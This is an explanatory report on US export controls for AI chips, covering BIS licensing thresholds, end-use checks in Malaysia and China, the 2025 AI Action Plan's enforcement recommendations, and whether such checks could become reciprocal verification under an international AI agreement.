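# US Export-Control Checks on AI Chips and the Prospect of Reciprocal Verification

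## Export enforcement and treaty verification: two ways of checking

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted foreign sales of the chips used to train and run advanced AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the restrictions. It decides which buyers may have the chips, attaches terms to some of the sales, and sends officials abroad to check whether buyers keep to those terms. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more of these checks. A data-centre owner in Malaysia may have to admit American officials, but no foreign government has a matching right to examine computing power in the United States.

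Researchers who study possible international AI agreements also want checks on chips, but ones that rival states would accept from each other. Whether American export checks could become mutual ones depends partly on how much the two differ.

### The chip and the licence

Training or running an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, and an AI chip does a great many of these operations at once. BIS draws its legal line by speed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula for the measure, total processing performance (TPP):

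TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry usually counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. A hypothetical chip that performs 500 trillion multiply-and-adds a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 8, or 8,000. The strictest class covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a high enough "performance density", which relates speed to the area of the chip. It includes graphics processors, tensor processors and custom designs, but excludes chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

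Governments find AI chips easier to control than the other ingredients of AI because chips are physical objects with serial numbers, while software can cross a border as a file. The largest models also need thousands of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, limit their proposals to the use of thousands of chips over several months, because a state could oversee activity on that scale without intruding on smaller users. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the chips strategic assets for national security. They describe a sales chain with only a few major distributors, although the resellers below them are small, numerous and scattered across the world. They also concede that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not take exceptional amounts of computing power,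 and that a determined user might find enough at home or through smugglers.

Whether a foreign sale needs a licence depends on how BIS assesses the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. The current list of destinations for advanced AI chips dates from 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers chips sold there more likely than normal to end up elsewhere. Sales in those five countries to companies with American headquarters stay exempt if the exporter reports them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the rule also restored licence requirements for three groups of countries that BIS lists for security, missile or arms-embargo reasons. The arms-embargo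 list, Country Group D:5, includes China.

Wherever in the world the chips are going, the exporter also needs a licence if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. That limit equals 2,500 chips at the 4,800 TPP threshold.

The exporter applies for the licence and holds it. BIS's *Part 750*, the part of its rules on licensing, describes the review process. BIS examines the item, the stated use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application, and their disagreements can go through three committees to the president. The government has 90 days to decide or to refer the case upward, but this period can pause while officials check the buyer abroad or ask the buyer's government for assurances about how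 the item will be used.

An export licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, in stated quantities, and usually lasts four years. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue, and BIS may revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. Some limits apply even when the licence doesn't state them. In 2014, BIS stopped routinely writing "no re-export without authorisation" into licences because the general rules already forbade it. Other conditions are specific to a sale. When BIS opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, it required the Chinese purchaser to have compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product. The exporter must pass such conditions on in writing, so a foreign buyer's duties usually reach it through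 its supplier, without any agreement between the two governments.

These duties outlast delivery. If they ended at the port, the controls would be of little use, since the first buyer could resell to anyone. BIS's *Part 734* claims jurisdiction over all items of US origin "wherever located", and over many foreign-made ones. The second claim matters because Taiwanese factories make most advanced AI chips. If a factory uses specified American technology, software or equipment to produce such a chip, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover it as they would a chip made in the United States.

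Avellar and Grunewald cite the US agencies' maxim that "the law follows the goods" and explain that foreign resellers are liable too. BIS can impose civil penalties on them unilaterally, while criminal cases against people abroad require indictment and extradition. But legal jurisdiction over a server in Malaysia does not give US inspectors physical access to it. Tracing chips that a foreign company owns requires access to its records and perhaps its premises, which they think may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.

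### What officials look for

Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. Smuggling into China is the familiar form, but chips can also be diverted without crossing a border, as when a buyer hands its servers to an unapproved company across town. Remote access, in which a customer elsewhere uses the chips over a network, does not move them, and as of July 2026 the EAR did not regulate it directly. In its announcement, BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the controls on physical shipment.

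An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer to confirm who holds an item and what it is for. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits BIS, describes two kinds. A pre-licence check tests whether the buyer is real and reliable, and a post-shipment verification tests whether the goods arrived and stayed there.

For a data centre, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company send its inventory and a map of its racks ahead of time. Inspectors then compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the government's records, take photographs and write up any discrepancy. This is difficult because BIS's licence and export files list what has shipped over time, not what should be on site today. Serial numbers may also be faked. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro had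 conspired to smuggle servers to China and had replaced them with non-working replicas that carried labels and serial-number stickers. One of the three allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

End-use monitoring is the broader term for all continuing oversight of exported items, including visits and the audits and periodic reports between them. For instance, some foreign data centres with a standing authorisation from BIS must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

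Location verification means any method of confirming where a chip is after export. An inspector can visit in person or check by video. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS require the owner to deliver a particular chip to the nearest US embassy within a day or two, but nobody yet uses this method for export control. Delay-based methods time a chip's reply to a known server and don't require a visit.

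### Where a chip is, who uses it, what it computes

Where a chip is, who uses it and what it is used for are separate questions, and answering one may leave the others open. A chip in an approved location can serve a forbidden customer, and an approved customer can run a forbidden job. Avellar and Grunewald sort their ten methods by the question each addresses and rate how well each would detect cheating. The ratings are their own judgement and do not come from trials. On-site inspection, which settles location, rates high. Background checks on customers rate medium, because a patient buyer can hide behind shell companies. Comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business rates low.

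Their other method for checking use is to audit how much computing each cloud customer has used. The auditor multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed used, the running time and the number of chips. A customer with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent for 30 days, has used about 10²⁴ operations. An auditor could use that figure to detect a breach of a cap on the amount of computing, but not to determine whether the operations went into a translation model or a weapons project.

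So export officials can learn a fair amount about location, something about identity and rather little about computation. Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with the computation. They want to establish which models, data and code ran on the chips, so that a verifier can test them against the rules. Their methods include security features inside the chips, outside devices that record network traffic or power use, and human sources such as whistleblowers and interviews with staff. The human sources need little preparation, but much of the hardware does not exist yet or has not faced a serious attempt to defeat it.

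### Conditions on a sale and promises between states

In export enforcement, the supplier has something the buyer wants, sets the terms of the sale, and afterwards looks for breaches. Baker and colleagues describe verification of an international agreement as checking that all parties follow rules they have agreed on. The parties want verification because each fears that if it slows its own AI development, it may fall behind a rival that only pretends to slow down. Each side lets the other check its compliance because it cannot otherwise rely on the other's restraint.

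Export enforcement needs no negotiation with the state it is aimed at. China did not have to agree before BIS tightened the rules on chips in Malaysia, and BIS can change the terms as soon as it finds a loophole. Export enforcement also spares the United States any foreign inspection of its own laboratories. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose models, data and code to theft. But a supplier can set terms only while buyers want its goods and cannot get equivalents elsewhere. Even a buyer that submits to every check learns nothing about what the supplier does with its own chips.

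The two kinds of checking also differ in coverage. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into confirming that owners use their computing power as they declare, and establishing that nobody has a hidden data centre. Even perfect export checks would not cover chips that the supplier kept at home or that a rival made for itself. This hardly matters for enforcing a sale, but for an agreement between the United States and China, such checks would leave out most of what each side wanted to know.

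Export enforcement and treaty verification overlap in places. An export licence sometimes rests on assurances from the buyer's government, which are already a small agreement between states. Refusing a check has consequences under both systems: BIS takes a blocked visit into account when it decides on a licence, and nuclear inspectors may presume that a state which will not cooperate is in violation. The two also share many techniques, such as counting serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see export control as a place to try out methods for later international agreements. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how a buyer used its chips, it might replace some bans on whole countries with narrower limits, and American firms could then sell more. Neither argument is a reason for the United States to accept inspection itself.

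### One sale, five questions

Arrangements of this kind can be compared by asking five questions: who checks, who is checked, whose consent the check needs, who receives the information, and what the checked side gets in return. A hypothetical sale shows how these questions apply.

A Californian company sells 2,000 of the 8,000-TPP chips described above to a Malaysian-owned data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The buyer has no American parent, so the seller needs a licence. BIS grants it on condition that the chips stay at the named site and that the buyer admits inspectors and reports on its customers twice a year. Some months after delivery, two American officials arrive to read serial numbers.

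The seller screens the buyer first, and BIS does the rest of the checking. Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to help because BIS's budget is small for the task, but no scheme exists to accredit them.

The checks apply to the Malaysian company and, indirectly, to its customers. The full purchase amounts to 16,000,000 TPP. If the company rents more than 1,500 of the chips to firms headquartered in China, it exceeds the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and needs a new authorisation, even though no chip has moved. The licence gives no one the right to count the chips that the seller runs in California.

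The company consented when it took the chips on those terms. In practice the Malaysian government must tolerate the visit too, since foreign officials are working on its territory. If either turns the inspectors away, BIS can revoke the licence or refuse the next one. Beijing has no say, although the rule is aimed at Chinese customers.

The findings go to BIS. US law keeps information about licence applications from the public unless the Commerce Secretary or the head of BIS approves its release, and the licence does not entitle the Malaysian government to a copy of the findings.

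In return, the company gets its chips and a better chance of buying more. That may be a good bargain for a business, but it gives Malaysia no assurance about American computing power. To get that assurance, Malaysian officials or a joint body would need the right to inspect the Californian site on similar terms. The seller has no commercial reason to offer that right, and Malaysia has little leverage to demand it because it has few other suppliers.

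## The 2025 AI Action Plan and its demands on foreign buyers

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out the Trump administration's policy towards foreign buyers of AI chips. The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and the third covers foreign buyers. The three officials who signed its introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, called its contents policy recommendations. They are not law, and a foreign company does not have to act on them until an agency writes a rule or puts a condition in a licence. The recommendations on export enforcement have no deadline or budget.

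The administration sees AI as a race, and the three officials wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. They believed the United States led in data centres, chips and models, and they wanted to turn that lead into a lasting alliance and stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". In the White House (2025) release that announced the plan, Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" and said he wanted the world to keep running on American technology.

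These aims make checks on buyers more important. The administration wants to keep chips out of China, but it also wants other countries to depend on American chips, so it can't refuse most foreign sales. It has to export chips in large numbers and then find out where they went.

### Two recommendations on enforcement

The White House's plan covers export enforcement in less than half a page. The plan argues that computing power brings economic growth and new military capabilities, so denying it to adversaries is a matter of national security and justifies "creative approaches". It first recommends that the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the National Security Council work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on AI chips to ensure that the chips "are not in countries of concern".

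That wording commits the government to little. A law firm's summary, *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), says Commerce is to identify location features "to impose" on advanced chips, but the White House asked officials only to explore them. The plan does not define a country of concern or specify a method. The sentence also does not limit the features to exported chips, although its purpose concerns only chips that end up abroad. The recommendation covers where a chip is but not who uses it.

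Under the second recommendation, Commerce would work with intelligence officials on enforcement worldwide. They would follow developments in AI chips to make sure they were monitoring every country through which chips might be diverted. Commerce would then "expand and increase end-use monitoring" in countries where the risk of diversion is high, especially those where BIS has no Export Control Officer (an enforcement official posted abroad). Buyers in these countries could expect more visits and questions. The plan leaves open whether their governments would have any say in the monitoring or see its findings.

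### What the plan asks of allies

Checks on American exports achieve little if another country will sell China the same goods without such checks. The White House therefore wanted allies to adopt American controls and not "backfill", meaning supply what American companies no longer may. It was particularly worried about chipmaking equipment. The United States and its allies already controlled the main machines but left many of the sub-systems inside them uncontrolled, and the plan recommends new controls on those parts.

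The plan names two penalties for allies that backfill anyway. The first is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the legal basis for American jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods, including chips from Taiwanese factories. BIS specifies which American inputs count and which destinations or customers trigger the rule. If a foreign-made product meets both tests, the seller needs an American licence, even if it never enters the United States.

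Suppose a company in an allied country makes a component for chipmaking machines and sells it to a Chinese factory, and its own government has no objection. If BIS extends the rule to components made with certain American software and bound for that factory, the company must apply to BIS for a license or give up the sale. If it ignores the rule, it risks penalties and may lose its American suppliers. The rule doesn't require the consent of the company's government, which makes it a strong threat, but only against companies that cannot easily replace the American inputs.

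The other penalty is a secondary tariff, a tax on one country's goods as punishment for its dealings with another. It could fall on industries unrelated to chips, so it puts pressure on the whole government.

Alongside the threats, the plan recommends sharing information on how to protect technology and developing a diplomatic strategy to "induce" key allies to adopt matching controls. The White House prefers plurilateral controls, which a chosen group of states adopts together, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies". It gives no reason in that passage, but one may be speed, since the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main multilateral forum for controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, works by consensus and includes Russia. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House complains that too many AI initiatives at the United Nations, the OECD and similar bodies have promoted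 burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies.

Members of such a plurilateral arrangement would apply the same rules to outsiders, but the plan does not propose that they inspect one another, so the arrangement would not be reciprocal verification. Members would also have unequal say over the rules. One recommendation has allies working with the United States on new controls, but another would have the shared system cover existing American controls and "all future controls", so an ally would be accepting rules that Washington had not yet written.

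### Computing power at home

For data centres in the United States, the White House mainly wanted faster construction. It recommended exempting more projects from environmental review, opening federal land to them, and considering a nationwide water permit that would let builders start without giving notice. It also wanted to keep adversaries' equipment out of the sites. For military and intelligence work, it proposed technical standards for data centres that could resist attacks by the most capable foreign states. The Defense Department would agree with cloud companies on priority use of their computers in a national emergency.

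Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, would test American companies' leading models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, "in partnership with frontier AI developers". These tests would not reveal how many chips a developer has or what else it uses them for. The plan does not recommend requiring owners of American data centres to report where their chips are or how customers use them, but it does recommend collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign AI projects.

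The plan does not mention foreign inspection of American computing power, and parts of it suggest the United States would refuse. President Trump's opening statement calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is hard to reconcile with letting a rival confirm that the United States is holding back. The United States is also unlikely to let foreign inspectors into data centres hardened against their governments.

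Still, the White House did not reject reciprocity in the plan. Its remark about treaty bodies concerns the spread of export controls among friendly states, and it objected only to relying on such bodies alone. It did not discuss an agreement with China to limit or inspect AI. A simple explanation is that the enforcement passages are about using powers American officials already had over exports, which do not depend on offering anything in return. The text therefore doesn't show how the administration would have answered a Chinese offer of mutual inspection, but it does show that anyone arguing for mutual inspection would first have had to challenge the aim of dominance.

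### The export order and its "security requirements"

On 23 July 2025 Trump also signed the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025). Under the order, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, servers and cloud services with data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government helps to sell the packages it selects, and its help can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk.

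The White House justified such support in the plan by arguing that other countries will turn to America's rivals if the United States fails to meet their demand for AI. The plan adds that the deals should meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", a phrase that does not appear in the White House order. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, a think tank explainer, treats the passage as a description of the order's goal. More concretely, the order requires each package to include measures to secure its models and systems, and each proposal to comply with American export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies, including guidance from BIS.

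In April 2026 the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports, published details in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The agency asked applicants to describe their security measures and the American or comparable cybersecurity standards these would meet. Applicants also had to identify any goods, destinations or users that might raise export-control problems and explain how they would comply. Companies owned or controlled by a country of concern could not take part as members, subcontractors or local partners.

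The agency presumed that a package had enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value came from the United States. In exceptional cases, a foreign company could supply the largest share of the hardware, or the AI models, for a package sold in its own country.

Most of these requirements fall on the seller, since an applicant did not have to name a buyer. They reach the foreign buyer later, through the contract and the export licence. A selected package can get priority in licence review, but the agency stated that selection does not guarantee approval. Our hypothetical Malaysian company could therefore choose a package that American diplomats had recommended and still have to wait for BIS to check the sale.

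Buyers gain financing and perhaps a faster answer, but no right to examine the seller's computing power. Some may be better placed than the Malaysian buyer to ask for that right, because the agency favours proposals for markets where American support could sway a choice between American technology and that of a country of concern. A buyer with such a choice has some leverage.

### The exports programme by late 2026

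The order gave Commerce 90 days to establish the American AI Exports Program. In late October 2025, the International Trade Administration (2025) published a notice stating that it had done so and asking the public for information. Some companies found the rollout unclear, according to Axios' *Commerce extends Trump's AI exports program deadline* (2025), and the department gave them until 13 December to comment on how the programme should work. When the next phase came in spring 2026, Under Secretary William Kimmitt argued in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI depended on the ability to export it to allies.

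Companies had submitted 78 applications by the summer deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said in IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that this was three times what the department had expected. Officials also warned that Commerce and the State Department had too few staff for the growing commercial diplomacy work. By 17 November, Commerce had selected a first group of 33 packages, according to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with particular export opportunities.

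The government may still fail to find a buyer for a package it has selected. Before applications closed, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway, and urged the administration to treat it as a tool of economic statecraft. The number of applications does not resolve this concern, because companies would also want help with sales they already planned to make.

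Commerce has meanwhile dealt directly with governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to allow exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.)

### Which enforcement measures followed

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than the plan on location checks. When it came out, a bipartisan group was already seeking a law requiring them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025). Some technology policy experts objected that a mandate would be hard to carry out and could drive trading partners to chips from other countries, an objection that depends on how good those chips are.

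The main new enforcement measure, a rule on remote access, came in November 2026, 16 months after the plan. In its summary of the rule, BIS listed licence requirements, checks on customers and reporting duties, but no location checks. The rule comes closer to the plan's second recommendation because it singles out countries by their risk of diversion. It also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to find out whether anyone in China or another D:5 country owns or controls their customers. This makes companies responsible for much of the monitoring but does not by itself increase the number of American officials abroad.

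BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status in the American export-control system, and that it could blacklist foreign companies involved. The White House made a similar threat of tariffs in the plan, but against allies that sell their own products to China rather than countries that allow American chips to be diverted.

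The plan had given Commerce the lead on enforcement, but BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the rule came out before a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, and left Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

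Criticism of Commerce was growing by then. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the country could not keep its lead in AI if the agency responsible failed to enforce its own controls. On 19 November the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), though it was unclear how many had arrived. The plan's enforcement measures are meant to catch diversion, so they would not have stopped these licensed sales.

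## US end-use checks on Chinese soil

BIS can refuse a sale to China from Washington, but finding out what happened to goods it allowed is harder, because American officials have to visit and need the Chinese government's permission to do so. These visits began after President Clinton's Beijing summit in June 1998, and officials had completed 100 by October 2000, according to the Commerce Department (2000). The two governments were still arguing over the terms of the visits 25 years later.

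### From shipping records to a finding

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS chooses end-use checks, as BIS staff explained it to the auditors. A specialist in the United States searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky products, buyers or destinations, then proposes a check to a supervisor. BIS issues targeting priorities, but when the auditors interviewed the eight specialists who had chosen checks related to Russia and Belarus, most did not say whether they used the priorities, and one did not know them. One specialist looked for shipments up to 12 months old, another up to five years. The specialists did much of the searching by hand, through millions of records.

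Once the supervisor agrees, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and tries to get the licence, invoice and shipping papers from the exporter. An export control officer then schedules the check with the US embassy and the host government. Where BIS has no officer nearby, agents may fly in from the United States.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists what the visiting official has to establish. The official checks whether the goods are at the site, whether the company can account for the whole shipment, and whether it is using the goods as the licence states. The official also looks for anything improper or evasive answers, and compares the serial numbers on the equipment with those supplied by the manufacturer. BIS's agents can make arrests and execute warrants in the United States, but they may not conduct an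 investigation while on a check abroad. If the company refuses them access, they can only record the refusal.

Officials have sometimes done less than the guidelines call for. GAO reviewed 428 post-shipment checks from fiscal years 2000 to 2002 and found that 62 had received a favourable rating although no official had seen the goods. In 104 cases, officials visited the importer's office, not the company using the item. More than three quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had received no training in electronics. These findings are old, but the 2026 audit suggests that record-keeping, at least, is still poor. Supporting documents were missing from the central system for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined.

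After the visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings and a supervisor decides. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company would not cooperate or had no office at its stated address.

### The Unverified List and the Entity List

An unfavourable rating should trigger a preliminary investigation and put the buyer on an internal watch list, so that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) examines later licence applications more closely. A buyer with an unverified rating also goes on the watch list, and the specialist may nominate it for the public Unverified List. BIS began that list in June 2002 with parties to past exports whom it had been unable to check for reasons outside US control.

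Companies on the Unverified List can still buy American goods, but their suppliers face extra paperwork, which serves as a warning to be careful. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an exporter must get a written statement from a listed company before sending it anything that does not need a licence, and must file an electronic record of every shipment to that company of goods subject to the EAR.

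The Entity List is much harsher. It names foreign companies and other parties that BIS considers a threat to American security or foreign policy interests. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed party with the goods specified in its entry, often everything the EAR covers, and BIS frequently refuses. BIS can list a company for reasons unrelated to a failed check, such as helping a foreign military.

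BIS does not always act on unverified checks. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General examined all 94 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS had failed to put 15 of the parties on the watch list and had added another 19 only after the auditors asked. Only eight of the 94 checks led BIS to add a party to the Unverified List. In one case, a company that supposedly received goods in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer BIS's request. The officer recommended listing the company, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

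BIS defended its checks by pointing out that almost 20 per cent of those related to Russia and Belarus had not been favourable. That is a fair sign that the specialists were choosing suspicious buyers. But most of those results were unverified, so BIS often had doubts about the buyer but no evidence of where the goods were.

### What a sample of 60 chips can reveal

An inspector doesn't have to read every serial number in a data centre. Suppose a Chinese company has declared 2,000 chips at one site and has secretly sold 100 of them, or 5 per cent. Inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips. Each pick has a 95 per cent chance of falling on a chip that is still there, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

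1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.046 ≈ 95 per cent

The number of picks needed depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the site. Sixty picks would work almost as well among 20,000 chips if 5 per cent were missing. If only 1 per cent were missing, 60 picks would find a gap about 45 per cent of the time, and the inspectors would need about 300 picks to get back to 95 per cent. They also have to keep the sample secret until they arrive, because a company that knew the 60 numbers in advance could make sure those chips were in place.

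The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a missing chip when they come to it. The replica servers described in the Super Micro indictment give reason to doubt this. Prosecutors filed the indictment in New York on 17 March 2026 (Nonpro Archive, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026), and it became public two days later. They allege that the defendants prepared the replicas again when Commerce officials planned their own inspection (eWeek, *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*). The company is not a defendant (Supermicro, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026).

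If the 100 missing chips have been replaced with fakes and the inspectors recognise half of the fakes they handle, each chip they pick has only a 2.5 per cent chance of exposing a missing one, and the chance of catching the company falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If they recognise none of the fakes, a bigger sample does not help. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works, look for signs of tampering on labels and check the identity of the people showing them round. These tests take longer than reading a sticker and require technical training that many of GAO's agents lacked.

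Inspectors draw their sample from a list of declared chips, so they would never select an undeclared one. If the same company kept another 500 smuggled chips in a building across town, inspectors could examine all 2,000 declared chips and find them genuine and in place without learning anything about the 500. To find those, they would need a lead, such as a tip-off, a shipping record or an unexplained electricity bill, and then permission to enter the undeclared building. The US proposals for location checks would help only with chips that can respond to a signal and whose owners allow them to.

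### The 2004 understanding

Before 2004, China restricted the number of checks and the goods they could cover. GAO found that American officials had to follow Chinese protocols for arranging and conducting each visit, while Russia and Hong Kong let them visit without notifying the authorities. China did allow some demanding inspections. In February 2003, after a day's training on the equipment, a team of engineers from the Commerce and Defense Departments examined chipmaking tools at a Chinese site and concluded that the company had complied with the licence conditions.

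In April 2004, China's vice-minister of commerce and the US under secretary in charge of BIS exchanged letters setting out an "end-use visit understanding". The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) describes it as a set of procedures for visits, with a way to consult when problems came up. The department expected it to lead to more high-technology exports to China.

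Under Secretary Kenneth Juster said in USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) that by October the visits were taking place on schedule, without "any resistance", and had not uncovered any diversion. He also said that countries that gave BIS the access it needed could expect more flexible licensing than countries that made access too difficult, so the Chinese government was trading access for goods.

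China kept a good deal of control over the checks. Its understanding with the United States relied on End-User Statements, in which China's commerce ministry vouches for the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006) proposed requiring a statement for all licensed goods worth more than $5,000, which the bureau hoped would make visits easier to arrange. The final rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2007) raised the threshold to $50,000 for most exports. Above that threshold, an American exporter selling licensed goods to a Chinese factory needed both a US license and a Chinese End-User Statement.

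Later in 2007, China made clear that a buyer's consent was not enough for a US check. BIS had created a programme that let trusted Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licences if they agreed to keep records and admit American reviewers. It approved the first five companies in October. That same month, China's commerce ministry announced that Chinese companies needed its permission to host foreign officials for interviews or investigations about export controls. The five companies therefore needed the ministry's permission to give BIS the access they had promised. The ministry also asked BIS to approve no more companies until the two governments had agreed on terms.

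BIS tried to use the 2004 understanding as a stopgap, but this meant asking the companies to obtain the End-User Statements that the programme was supposed to spare them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) recommended suspending the programme until there was a proper agreement. The two governments reached one in January 2009, and American officials then began their reviews, according to GAO's later update.

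Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the 2004 understanding worked. GAO counted 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials that BIS approved for China between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, of which 903 required a check after shipment. GAO called the checks on such goods "limited" even after 2004, but the Commerce Department would not let it publish how many took place, arguing that the figure could help violators.

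### Whether China received a matching right

The public documents on the 2004 understanding and the 2009 agreement describe only American rights to carry out checks in China. The Commerce Department fact sheet concerns visits to confirm that American goods in China have reached the right users, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the same purpose two years later. Neither mentions Chinese officials visiting American companies. The GAO update describes the 2009 agreement as covering reviews of Chinese facilities in the trusted-buyer programme. The US government classified both the understanding and the agreement, so a secret clause giving China similar rights is possible.

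China gained a channel for complaints, the prospect of more high-technology imports, and an agreed procedure that gave its commerce ministry a say in when and where American officials went. In April 2006 the two countries' commerce ministries said in a joint statement that full implementation of the understanding was essential to trade in strategic goods (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), and they set up a working group on high-technology trade. Consultation of this kind lets China object to how the United States conducts its checks, but it would not let China count chips in the United States.

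### The 2022 deadlines

On 7 October 2022, the day it introduced its first broad controls on AI chips, BIS also set a time limit on Chinese delays. If a host government's inaction prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the obstruction lasts another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said in Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the aim was to prevent diversion of American technology.

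According to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day, removed nine, and immediately started the second 60-day period for those already listed. The memory-chip maker YMTC was among the additions.

The policy punishes companies for their government's inaction. A Chinese manufacturer might be willing to accept a check, but the 2007 announcement requires the ministry to agree first. If the ministry hasn't responded after about four months, the manufacturer could lose its American suppliers. BIS can defend this on security grounds, since goods that nobody can check are equally risky whoever is to blame. The policy also gives the manufacturer a strong reason to press the ministry for a visit.

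This appears to have worked for a time. In August 2023, BIS removed 27 parties from the Unverified List, a step it normally takes after confirming that they are genuine. Later that month, Axelrod led the American side at the first meeting of a new US–China group for exchanging information on export enforcement. According to Export Compliance Daily (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the Americans had been clear about how they expected checks "to happen and to be enabled". She described the talks as a way to reduce misunderstanding of American enforcement, which is a more modest aim than having each side inspect the other.

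### Staff and money in 2025 and 2026

In fiscal year 2004, BIS completed about 600 visits in almost 100 countries. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 2,988 checks across fiscal years 2022 and 2023, about 1,500 a year. BIS had 11 export control officers in 10 locations at the time, and they carried out most of the checks. If they had done all of them, each officer would have completed two to three a week, in addition to travelling and writing reports.

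The auditors criticized BIS for checking less than 1 per cent of exported items. BIS objected that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm goods, pose little risk. In March 2026 it also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, partly on the grounds that the number depends on whether officers can get access. That is probably true, and it applies especially in China.

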